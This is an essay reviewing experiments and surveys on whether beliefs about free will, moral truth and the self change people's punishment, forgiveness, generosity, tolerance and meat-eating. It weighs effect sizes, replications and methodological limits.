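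None of the three experiments measured support for punishment as a deterrent, so the paper's only evidence that disbelief does not reduce this support comes from the survey.

### Pooled results and professional judges

*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), the meta-analysis that found no clear effect on cheating, also pooled nine experiments on punishment. Manipulations meant to weaken belief in free will reduced punishment by $g$ = 0.15, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07, so the effect was not significant. Correcting for small-study bias brought the estimate to zero, though that correction is as unreliable here as it was for cheating.

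This is fairly good evidence that the average effect of the usual texts is not as large as in Shariff and colleagues' experiments, but it does not rule out the smaller effect that their survey implies. By the same reasoning as for cheating, that effect would be about 0.07 (0.29 × 0.24), and an experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect it reliably.

The texts may also fail to address what people care about when they blame someone. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, found that threatening people's belief in free will did not change their blame or punishment decisions. They propose that this is because moral judgments depend on whether the particular person being judged had a choice, not on whether people in general have free will. Someone who has just agreed that all behavior has causes can still distinguish a planned killing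 from a death caused by a driver's first seizure.

Shariff and colleagues suggested that exposure to brain science might make judges less punitive. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, with 87 German judges recruited through professional mailing lists. The judges read one of the two Crick passages and then sentenced the offenders in ten cases, mostly killings, invented with the help of a working judge. Those who read the argument against free will believed in free will less afterwards ($d$ = 0.56), but their average sentence was 110 months, compared with 115 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

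Genschow and colleagues suggest that legal training protects judges from this kind of influence, but their data are too limited to show that it does. The confidence interval for the difference runs from sentences about a year longer to almost two years shorter, and their Bayesian analysis found only "anecdotal" evidence of no effect. The judges also had little experience in criminal law, averaging less than three years, compared with 16 in private law. In an exploratory analysis, judges who had read a text arguing against free will said they had focused more on retribution than on deterrence, which is the opposite of what Greene and Cohen would expect.

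A related effect has held up better. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017), in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, studied people's tendency to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook their situation. Reading Crick's argument weakened this tendency by $d$ = 0.41 among 164 people and by 0.19 in a preregistered replication with 504. FORRT, an organization that tracks replications, lists another successful replication from 2024. If people attribute a crime less to the offender's character, they might blame him less. But a change of 0.19 in how people explain behavior would probably change how they punish it by much less.

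### Forgiving real offenses

Jurors in an invented case have no relationship with the offender. Walton, Bode and Bastian asked people about wrongs from their own lives, in two experiments published in 2026 as *Undermining free will belief increases forgiveness of self and others*.

In the first experiment, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone, read arguments for or against free will, and then reported how ashamed or self-forgiving they felt. Those who read the arguments against free will were more self-forgiving ($d$ = 0.36, according to a University of Melbourne summary). In the second experiment, 262 people wrote about a time someone had hurt them. Those who read the arguments against free will were more forgiving of that person and felt less hatred.

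In Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*, Walton describes both experiments and emphasizes that participants' sense of accountability "remained intact". They still agreed that the person who had done the harm was responsible and at fault, and that people should try to avoid causing harm. This is close to Pereboom and Caruso's prediction of less anger without a loss of moral standards. However, a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because an experiment with 130 people in each group would miss a true fall of 0.2 standard deviations in accountability about two times out of three.

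A bigger problem is that the comparison group read arguments *for* free will. In the meta-analysis, such comparisons produced a gap in belief of 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 when the comparison group read a neutral text. If Walton and his colleagues' texts had similar effects, more than half of the gap in belief between their groups came from people whose belief had become stronger. The experiments may then show that defending free will makes people harsher, but provide little evidence on whether attacking it makes them kinder. A third group that read a neutral text would have separated the two effects. Demand effects are also possible.

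### Whether wanting to punish strengthens the belief

Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) tested the same link outside the laboratory in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, a survey of 8,917 people. Participants read ten short accounts of minor wrongs, such as keeping extra change from a parking attendant or denting a parked car and driving off, and rated from 1 to 7 how much each wrongdoer deserved punishment. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.11 points higher, after controls for age, gender, religion and politics. The confidence interval is narrow (0.09 to 0.13), so the link is almost certainly real, but it is only a tenth of a standard deviation. How important religion was in a person's life predicted punitiveness more strongly (0.18).

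Countries with stronger average belief in free will were also more punitive, but the survey's scales may not be comparable across countries. There was no significant link with national support for the death penalty, though data were available for only 38 countries.

The survey can't show that belief in free will makes people punitive, because it measured both at the same time. A strict upbringing might produce both. Some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would create a small correlation by itself. Or people who want to punish may come to believe in free will because it justifies punishment.

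*Free to punish* (Clark, Luguri and colleagues, 2014) argues that the desire to punish strengthens people's belief in free will. Shariff and three of his coauthors on the sentencing paper also worked on this one. In one of its five studies, people reported stronger belief in free will after considering an immoral act than after considering a neutral one, and another study traced this to a desire to punish. In a third, students believed in free will more after learning that someone in their class had cheated. Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, also reports that people thought history's villains had more freedom of choice than its heroes.

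Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. In three attempts, Monroe and Ysidron (2019) did not find that thinking about immoral acts strengthened people's general belief in free will. According to FORRT, they did find that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does something neutral. They argued that this effect is not specific to immorality, because people attribute more free will to anyone who breaks a norm, including by doing something unusually good or merely strange.

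Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, replied with 14 new studies, half of them preregistered, with 4,014 participants in total, and pooled the existing data. Wanting to punish had a clear effect on how much free will people attributed to a particular wrongdoer ($r$ = 0.25) and a weaker effect on their general belief in free will ($r$ = 0.13). The effect on general belief was close to zero ($r$ = 0.04) when the questions about free will were scattered through a longer questionnaire, as they were in Monroe and Ysidron's replications. The result also held in eight studies where the immoral act was no more unusual than the act in the comparison group, which counts against the norm-breaking explanation. Even so, the published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), calls the evidence "not dispositive".

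A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.26. On current estimates, the desire to punish strengthens belief in free will more than arguments against free will weaken punishment, although the 0.26 comes from the theory's proponents. Both effects could occur together, which would limit how much philosophy can influence criminal justice. If a horrifying crime strengthens people's belief in free will, arguments against it will be least persuasive when the public is angriest. Consistent with this, Shariff and colleagues cite a finding by Krueger and others that people who believed more in free will were more punitive only toward offenses that did not arouse strong emotion.

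### Whether less blame is a moral gain

If disbelief does make people blame less, Walton thinks this would mostly be good. Shame is associated with depression and suicide, hatred motivates revenge and harms the person who feels it, and forgiving people tend to have better relationships. If people can give up shame and hatred and still accept responsibility, they lose little of value. Clark and colleagues' account adds another reason to welcome the change. If people convince themselves of free will because they already want to punish, some of their harshness is poorly justified. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog worries that this could lead to overly long prison sentences.

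But blame also has benefits. Punishing a cheat often takes time or money, and Shariff and colleagues note that outrage may make people willing to punish anyway. Someone who easily forgives a partner's repeated mistreatment may stay when they should leave.

Forgiving yourself raises a different difficulty, because the person who benefits also did the harm. If a man has humiliated his brother and feels better after reading that he could not have done otherwise, he has less discomfort to motivate the apology his brother may still be waiting for. Walton acknowledges that too much self-forgiveness could reduce the motivation to change. *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review of the field, lists less "learning from one's misdeeds" among the effects of disbelief. The meta-analysis includes two published experiments on learning, both by Stillman and Baumeister in 2010, but they come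 from the same early literature whose findings on cheating later failed to replicate.

How self-forgiveness affects later behavior depends largely on whether it reduces guilt or shame. Psychologists often distinguish guilt, the sense of having done something bad, from shame, the sense of being bad. Guilt tends to make people want to repair the harm, while shame tends to make them hide or lash out. Walton and his colleagues measured self-forgiveness partly as an absence of shame, and their participants still admitted fault, so the motive to make amends may well have survived. Ratings of shame and fault can't show whether it did. That would require a follow-up some weeks later, recording how many people in each group had apologized to the person they hurt and how many had done the same thing again.

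## Beliefs about moral truth, and the conduct of people who study ethics

Moral antirealists deny that there are moral facts comparable to the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. Unlike someone who only stops believing in free will, they cannot think that theft is wrong whatever anyone says about it. Many antirealists are relativists, who think that a moral claim can be true only by the standards of some person or culture. Antirealists usually have moral values too, but critics expect them to take those values less seriously. In 2011 Paul Ryan, then a member of the US House of Representatives, called moral relativism the biggest problem in America.

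### A canvasser's question

*Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) reported the first direct test. Durwin stood near subway stations in greater Boston, wearing the vest of a charity that helps poor children, and 138 people stopped to talk to him. He gave them the charity's usual pitch, asked for a monthly donation, and tried to persuade those who refused. Before the pitch, he asked about a third of them whether they agreed that, wherever a person comes from, "some things are just morally right or wrong". He asked another third whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". The rest heard only the pitch.

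The question about moral realism doubled the share of people who agreed to donate. The published test statistics imply that 23 of the 46 people who heard it agreed, compared with 11 of the 47 who heard no question and 11 of the 45 who heard the antirealist question. Because the groups were small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase over no question is wide, from about 8 to 45 percentage points.

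If relativism weakens moral motivation, as Ryan worries, people who had just agreed that morality has no absolute answers should have given less than people who heard only the pitch. They didn't, but this is weak reassurance because the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 18. As far as the experiment shows anything, it shows that a reminder of moral truth increases giving, rather than that doubt about it reduces giving.

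The questions also probably changed no one's beliefs. All but one of the people who were asked a question said yes, whether it favored realism or antirealism. Many of those who said yes to realism would presumably have said yes to antirealism if Durwin had asked about that instead. Young and Durwin chose uncontroversial wording because they wanted to bring one view to mind rather than persuade people of it. They did not measure what people believed beforehand, and they expected the effect to disappear if people considered both views at once.

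The question may also have influenced people in other ways. It mentions people from anywhere in the world, and it came just before a pitch about poor children worldwide. Young and Durwin suggest that realism may make people feel connected to strangers through a shared morality. Durwin's expectations could also have affected the results, because he was trying to persuade people face to face and knew both the hypothesis and which question he had asked. He and Young report that they found the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis, which makes this explanation less likely.

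In their second experiment, Young and Durwin asked 200 people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. Nobody donated any money, so the answers are stated intentions. The analysis covered 191 people, leaving out five who disagreed with the opening question and four who left questions blank. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one, and $6.17 after a control question about the benefits of online studies. By the usual formula, the realist question raised the stated gift by $d$ = 0.35 compared with the antirealist question and 0.52 compared with the control. The antirealist question again did not differ significantly from the control.

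The second experiment did not reproduce the main result of the first, although the two appear to agree. On the street, the realist question changed *whether* people gave. Online, it increased the amount, mainly because more people said they would give the whole $20. But only 80 percent of the realist group would give anything, compared with 90 percent of each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Young and Durwin suggest, perhaps rightly, that almost everyone online was willing to give something because they could pick their own charity.

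### Relativism and cheating

Rai and Holyoak (2013) studied dishonesty rather than generosity. They led some people to think about morality in relativist terms and others to think of it as a matter of objective truth. According to Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?*, the relativist group was more likely to cheat in a lottery and to say they would be willing to steal, though only the cheating counts as behavior. This difference could arise because relativism weakened people's restraint or because objectivism strengthened it. Young and Durwin's control groups lend some support to the second explanation.

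Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either paper. That matters because both relied on a brief prompt, as did the early free-will experiments on cheating, which mostly failed to replicate. Young and Durwin thought that religious words might have made people more generous in earlier experiments by bringing moral truth to mind. But *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* reports that, in recent work, explicit religious reminders had only small effects on generosity and similar behavior, and subtle ones appear to have none. Given these results, reading one sentence about moral truth probably does not double donations.

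People may also become relativists slowly, through experience. In eight studies with about 2,200 people, Maddux, Galinsky and their coauthors (2018) found that people who had experienced many foreign countries behaved less morally. They attribute this to greater relativism. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes the effects as fairly small. Foreign travel also changes other things that could affect behavior, such as how far a student is from relatives who would be ashamed of her.

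The Scientific American article suggests that relativism probably makes a negligible difference in most everyday situations, because a relativist still feels sympathy for other people and wants to stay out of jail. In its author's online survey of more than 100 Americans, about 64 percent of the answers were relativist. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but if relativism is anywhere near that common, most relativists must live fairly ordinary moral lives.

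### Whether belief in moral truth makes people intolerant

Some philosophers, called "moral abolitionists", have the opposite worry. They think people should stop making moral judgments altogether, partly because such judgments make disagreements more bitter. Garner, a leading abolitionist, argues that Americans could have accepted a compromise on abortion if neither side had claimed a moral right.

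Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, suspected that moral realism, rather than morality itself, causes the trouble. In their first study, they asked 159 people online about practices ranging from selling children on the internet to getting a tattoo. They counted someone as a realist about a practice only if the person said that one of two people who disagree about it must be wrong, even if the two came from cultures with opposite views, and even if they lived in worlds where God gave opposite commands. The participants also said whether they would be friends with someone who disagreed with them, debate the issue, or shun a person who engaged in the practice.

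Realism about an issue predicted intolerance of people who disagreed, but classing the issue as moral did not. Realists tended to hold stronger convictions and to think that more people in their community agreed with them, and these two differences accounted for the link. Realism itself may therefore have no effect, since someone who feels strongly about an issue may both call it a matter of fact and avoid people on the other side. Intolerance is also sometimes a virtue. Most people, for example, would think less of someone who stayed friends with a defender of child-selling.

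Tolerance may also influence beliefs about moral truth. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, cite a 2020 experiment in which manipulating people's tolerance of other groups made them see morality as less objective. Moss and colleagues propose that people use statements about moral truth partly to show how much disagreement they will accept, saying "we can both be right" to keep the peace or "one of us must be wrong" to show allies that they will not back down.

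Four of their five studies fit this idea. In one, 440 people each judged 16 imaginary survey respondents, who agreed or disagreed with them about issues such as incest and racial discrimination. Participants rated realists as less tolerant than relativists whether or not the respondent agreed with them. But they thought realists had better characters than relativists when the respondent agreed with them, and worse when the respondent disagreed. In another study, 352 people said how they would try to impress someone. If that person disagreed with them, 67 percent thought it more important to look tolerant than to look committed to their values, compared with 21 percent if the person agreed.

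The fifth study was a more realistic test. Moss and colleagues told some of 1,094 people that a future participant, who either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue, would see and judge their answers. This made no detectable difference to whether they gave a realist or a relativist answer, though they may not have cared about the judgment of an anonymous stranger they would never meet. The five studies show that people expect moral realists to treat others worse, but none measured whether realists actually do.

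A belief in moral truth could make people both more generous and more intolerant if it mainly strengthens their commitment to whatever they already think is right. Young and Durwin chose a charity for poor children because almost everyone approves of helping them, and they note that a pro-life or pro-choice charity might have produced different results. They also cite research linking moral conviction to suicide bombing, which the bomber may regard as a duty. Their unpublished pilot data did not show that realists are more punitive. If realism does strengthen existing commitments, its effect on conduct will depend on what those commitments are, and the average effect across everyone will be of little use in predicting it.

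### Ethics professors

A sentence on a street corner is very different from years of thinking about right and wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust compared professors who specialize in ethics with other professors. If studying moral theory improves conduct, ethicists should behave better than colleagues with similar jobs and incomes.

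*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) lists many measures on which ethicists behaved no better than their peers. Ethicists were no better at giving to charity, donating blood, registering as organ donors, answering students' emails, voting or keeping in touch with their mothers. They were no less likely to steal library books, litter or behave rudely at conferences. Their peers did not rate them as morally better, and in 1930s Germany ethicists were no less likely to join the Nazi party.

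Some of these measures are self-reports, but others, such as missing library books, don't depend on honest reporting. If studying ethics had a large benefit, it would probably show up in at least some of them. But professors choose their own fields. If ethics attracts people who find it hard to behave well, studying it might improve their behavior only to the average. Ethicists also disagree about moral realism, so the comparison tests the effect of studying ethics rather than of any belief about moral truth.

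The ethicists' opinions did differ from those of other professors on eating meat. Philosophy professors were much more likely to say that it is morally bad, but they reported eating meat about as often. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but the ethicists there both disapproved of meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

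### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel then worked with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* has persuaded many readers to give up meat. Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, while Schwitzgebel, thinking of the ethics professors he had studied, expected no detectable change.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the other half covered the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that it is wrong to eat meat, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with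 footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43 percent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the students who had discussed charity.

Campus meal cards recorded 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and did not change in the charity group, so Schwitzgebel had guessed wrong. According to a summary of the findings quoted in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, there was no sign that students went back to eating more meat during the two months of records.

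This is much better evidence than any on moral realism, because real purchases cost students something and they had no reason to think about researchers while ordering lunch. But teaching assistants led the discussions and chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose the meat topic were vegetarians who knew the hypothesis. Students were sorted into groups almost at random in one term but not in the other. Schwitzgebel and his coauthors had not expected to get the meal-card data and could not preregister their analysis of it. A planned measure based on $10 restaurant vouchers showed no effect because few students used them.

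They repeated the experiment in 2019 with assistants whose diets varied. This time every group read Rachels, and half also watched a film about factory farming in class. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante had meanwhile run a similar experiment in economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles, where students heard about meat's effect on the climate and the health benefits of eating less of it.

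| Experiment | Students with purchase records | Purchases with meat, before and after the class | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Riverside experiment | 495, both groups | 52%, then 45% | 52% both times |
| Second Riverside experiment | 113 taught, 226 not | 51%, then 42% | no change |
| Occidental College | 215, both groups | 58%, then 54% | 65–67% throughout |

The Riverside figures cover purchases of at least $4.99, and the Occidental figures cover all campus lunches and dinners. Three successive declines in meat-eating, at two colleges, are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison group in the second Riverside experiment was students who had not enrolled in the courses, and they may have differed from those who had. At Occidental, the two groups ate different amounts of meat before the teaching began.

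How long the change lasts is less clear. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat purchases at Occidental gradually returned to about their old level by the end of the academic year. The Occidental team later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023). Schwitzgebel and his coauthors had planned to follow their second group for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented this. Nina Strohminger, a psychologist who doubted that one day in class could do so much, told Scientific American that another nudge might reverse even a real effect.

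It is also unclear whether the argument caused the change. Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most, because students saw vegetarians leading ordinary lives, and that rational argument mattered least. Cokelet and Singer give reason more credit. The second experiment supports each side a little. After the class, 54 percent of students thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical, up from 37 percent. Opinions changed as much among students who had not seen the film as among those who had, so the reading and discussion were evidently enough to change what students said they believed. But Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* notes that purchases were the one outcome on which the film made a substantial difference. If that difference is real, the footage changed what students bought without changing their opinions, but it may be due to chance, because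 only 113 students were divided between the two versions of the class.

### General theories and particular acts

The studies of ethics professors and students suggest that general moral theory changes conduct very little, while an argument about a specific act can change whether people do it. Research on learning gives good reason to expect this, since students apply classroom material more readily when they can easily see where it applies. Someone who has read Rachels's argument for vegetarianism knows what to change at meals. Becoming convinced that moral facts exist gives a person no particular instructions to follow, and someone who decides they don't exist still has the same habits, friends and sympathies as before.

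But the two kinds of research are hard to compare, because nobody has examined thousands of purchases or donations after a course on whether moral truth exists. Such a course might have an effect of the same size. The one striking result for a general belief, Young and Durwin's finding that donations doubled, goes against the pattern, and it is harder to dismiss because nobody has tried and failed to repeat it.

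The classes also did not need to change anyone's metaphysical beliefs to change students' conduct. A student can remain a relativist and still conclude that factory farming is wrong, because she notices that it conflicts with her own concern for animals. Her conduct then changes because she has applied values she already had.

The ethics professors also don't fit the pattern well. They have encountered the arguments against eating meat many times, yet only the German-speaking ones seem to have acted on them. A specific argument may therefore need something else to change behavior permanently, such as a vegetarian friend or a canteen with decent meatless meals.

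## Believing that there is no lasting self

Philosophers have mostly expected no-self belief, the belief that no single self persists through a person's life, to make people behave better. By contrast, many people fear that others will behave worse once they stop believing in free will or moral truth. According to the abstract of the University of Oxford's *2015 Welcome & Loebel Lecture in Neuroethics* (2015), people who accept no-self belief are supposed to become more generous, less punitive and less afraid of death.

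### From no self to generosity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit denied that some deep fact, such as having the same soul, makes someone the same person throughout life, as most people assume. He thought that there is only a gradually changing body and a series of memories, plans and traits, whose connections can be stronger or weaker. A woman of 30 shares most of her psychology with herself next week and much less with herself at 70. If those connections justify her special concern for her own future, she has less reason to put herself at 70 ahead of other people.

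Someone who believes there is no lasting self has less reason to fear death, which on this view means only that no later experiences will be linked to her present ones in the right way. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind. He then cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, separates two claims that Parfit treated as one: that it is rational to care less about death, and that thinking about the argument will make people care less. The second is a prediction about human psychology, and Parfit's main evidence for it was his own experience.

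The Buddhist version is much older. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the Indian philosopher Śāntideva. He argued that people who believe in a self treat their own as the center of the moral world, but nobody is entitled to that position because everyone else could claim it too. Suffering is bad no matter who feels it, he argued, and a person who understands this will try to relieve anyone's. He also thought that fear of death makes people cling to themselves, so someone who sees through the illusion of a self should become both less afraid and less selfish.

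The argument needs the premise that everyone's suffering matters, because caring less about one's own future does not mean caring more about others. Suppose a woman divides $100 in proportion to how much she cares about each recipient. Her weights are 1 for herself now, 1 for herself next year and 0.5 for strangers, so they get $40, $40 and $20. If Parfit's argument then halves her concern for herself next year, the split becomes $50, $25 and $25. Strangers get $5 more, although she cares about them no more than before, and she spends $10 more on herself today. If she had not cared about strangers at all, they would have got nothing before or after the change.

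If a woman's own death matters less because no lasting self dies, a stranger's death also matters less by the same argument. The argument may remove her reason for favoring herself without giving her a reason to favor the stranger.

### What Tibetan monastics said

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested these predictions on people who had grown up with the doctrine. They surveyed monks and nuns from Tibetan monasteries in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, who were nearly all Christian or nonreligious. The Asian participants filled in paper questionnaires in their own languages, and the Americans answered online. The researchers also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

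In one study, 520 people completed two measures of belief in a lasting self. They rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with two statements that a core self stays exactly the same over time.

The researchers measured fear by giving 1,585 people a 31-item questionnaire about what frightened them about the prospect of dying a year from now. Four items concerned self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

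Finally, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and could take the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they refused it, it would go to a similar stranger with the same disease. They made the choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Someone who cared equally about both lives would give the medicine away once the stranger would gain more than six months.

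| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine in all ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
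| Nonreligious Americans | as above | as above | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 2.23 | – |

The monastics denied the self more strongly than any other group, and every one of them rated their similarity to themselves in five years as zero. Yet they feared self-annihilation far more than the other groups, and nearly three-quarters would have kept six months of life for themselves even if the stranger would have gained more than five years. On the medicine choices, they were about one standard deviation more selfish than each of the other groups. That may understate the gap, because so many of them gave the most selfish possible answer.

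The paper's abstract describes the monastics as more afraid of death than any other group, which is too broad. Their overall fear of death was higher than the Hindus' but about the same as the other groups'. Only their fear of self-annihilation was unusually high, and that is the fear the no-self doctrine is supposed to cure. This pattern also makes it unlikely that they simply tended to choose high numbers.

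### Four explanations

Garfield and colleagues' account of the same research gives some reason to think that the monastics believed the no-self doctrine and were not just reciting it. The researchers asked people about a horse that scientists had altered to look like a deer, and about a tie that had been turned into shoelaces. Lay Tibetans, Hindus and Americans were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, as if animals had a hidden essence. The monastics distinguished much less between the two cases. Their training had evidently changed how they thought about essences, even in a question that did not mention the self.

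Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics believed there is no lasting self but still felt that they had one. When you remember your first kiss, it seems to have happened to *you*, even if you believe there is no lasting self. They point to the autobiography of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan Buddhist, who describes the grief that overcame him years earlier when he found his mother's bones. He seems to describe the grief as his own, not as a different person's. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine leaves this sense of continuity within a lifetime intact but removes the belief that a self continues after death. On this account, the monastics expect to lose the only self they feel they have, while Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive. Garfield and colleagues conclude that for someone who wants to become less selfish and less fearful, "a little Buddhism may be worse than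 none at all."

This explains why the doctrine might fail to comfort people, but not why the monastics were so much more frightened than the nonreligious Americans. An atheist who feels like one continuous person and expects nothing after death also stands to lose his only self. Yet the nonreligious Americans scored 3.33 for fear of self-annihilation, close to the Christians' 3.11. The monastics reported no less belief in life after death than the other religious groups, although someone who thinks no self passes into the next life may find little comfort in rebirth. Wilkinson mentions that the doctrine could also increase fear because someone who sees life as a succession of selves may feel that they die many times.

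A related explanation is that the monastics had studied the doctrine but had not meditated enough. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa distinguished a belief in the self that comes from bad philosophy, which good philosophy can remove, from an innate clinging to the self that only years of meditation can remove. None of the survey participants were long-term meditators, so they may have lost the belief but kept the clinging. This hypothesis is reasonable, but its defenders could explain any Buddhist's fear by saying that he needs more practice. To test it, they would have to specify in advance how much practice is enough.

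A third explanation is cultural difference. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnography of Tibetan Buddhist practice, reports that practitioners fear death because they understand it intimately, and that they use the fear to fight desire and attachment. A monk who says annihilation frightens him may be describing a feeling that his training encourages. However, the senior scholars thought a good Buddhist should have little fear of annihilation, so the monastics were not giving the approved answer.

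Tibetan culture in general can't explain the result, because lay Tibetans had the lowest fear of annihilation of any group surveyed. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese Buddhists had much weaker belief in a core self than Americans, but feared annihilation about as much. If no-self belief caused the fear, we would expect their fear to fall between that of the Americans and the monastics. The cause may instead be something else about monasteries, including who enters them. People troubled by death may be more likely to become monks.

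The medicine choice was also hypothetical, so the answers are stated intentions. Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were more honest about what they would do, but see no good reason to think that all the other groups were less honest. The idea is plausible, though, since people often promise more than they deliver and monastics take vows against lying. The monastics may also have thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's. Neither suggestion explains their greater fear of annihilation.

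Of these explanations, the best one for why the promised benefits did not appear is that people accept the doctrine without feeling it. The extra fear and selfishness seem more likely to come from something particular to monastic life. The survey gives little reason to think that believing there is no lasting self makes people selfish, but it seriously challenges the claim that sincerely accepting the doctrine is enough to make them generous.

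### Experiments on the future self

Psychologists can alter how much people expect to change, though they can't randomly assign people to a Tibetan upbringing. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether people who feel less connected to their future selves are less willing to wait for a reward.

In the first of five studies, 141 students about to graduate read that graduation would either transform their core identity or leave it as it was. They then chose between a gift card the following week and a more valuable one in a year. One participant would receive a real card. Students who had read that their identity would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait a year, compared with $51 for the others ($d$ ≈ 0.42, calculated from the published test statistic).

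The second study's results count against the idea that people who expect to change take the money early because they don't know what they will want later. Some of its 118 participants could wait to choose a shop until they received the card. Reading about an unstable identity made them about as impatient as those who had to choose in advance. In separate pretests, similar texts weakened people's sense of connection to their future selves but did not detectably change their mood or make the future seem less certain.

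The third study used a subtler method with 97 students. Some judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, and others judged how easily they could think of ten. Thinking of ten seems harder, so students in that group tended to doubt that their identity would stay stable. On average, they would wait 1.8 months less than the other group for a laptop whose price was due to fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over a year. They also discounted future money more steeply, as did the ten-reason group in a fourth study of 71 adults online. The fifth study measured 57 students' sense of connection to their future selves without trying to change it, and this predicted their patience three weeks later ($r$ = 0.29).

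The third study's results look too large for the proposed mechanism. Judging ten reasons instead of two lowered connection by about 0.47 standard deviations. If connection influences patience as strongly as the correlation in the fifth study suggests, patience with money should have fallen by

$$0.47 \times 0.29 \approx 0.14$$

standard deviations. It actually fell by about 0.67. The task may have affected patience in some other way, the small sample may have exaggerated the effect, or the six-point picture scale may have measured connection poorly.

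The studies of giving used similar methods. In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) offered people a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and asked how much of it they would give to Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. If no-self arguments work as Parfit thought, people who expect to change should give more of the money due in a year than people who expect to stay the same, because it would otherwise go to someone less like them. The two groups should give about the same amount when the money is due in a week.

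| Study | People | How connection varied | Gifts due in a year | Gifts due in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 online | Measured after the choice | Less connected people gave more ($r$ = −0.26) | No link ($r$ = 0.04) |
| 2 | 155 online | Number of reasons, then a text | Less connected people gave more ($d$ ≈ 0.85) | No detectable difference |
| 3 | 140 students | A text | Less connected people gave more ($d$ ≈ 0.57) | No detectable difference |

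Each $d$ here is calculated from the published test statistic for gifts due in a year. In the third study, people who had read that they would change were also less patient with their own money, and less patient people gave more of next year's bonus.

A fourth study asked 68 adults in Chicago to imagine dividing $155 between their future selves and one of the ten people closest to them, not counting partners and children. Participants gave more when they felt closer to that person than to their future selves. Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous?* reports a difference of $10 to $20.

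These results fit Parfit's prediction, but they fit the $100 example just as well. Every dollar for the charity came out of the giver's own future income, so people may have given more only because they cared less about having the money themselves. If they had come to care more about poor children, one might expect them to give more in a week too, but they did not. Bartels and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that their prediction applies to people who already want to help others, and that all their tasks forced a choice between the recipient and the future self. They do not claim that a weaker connection to the future self makes people more generous in general.

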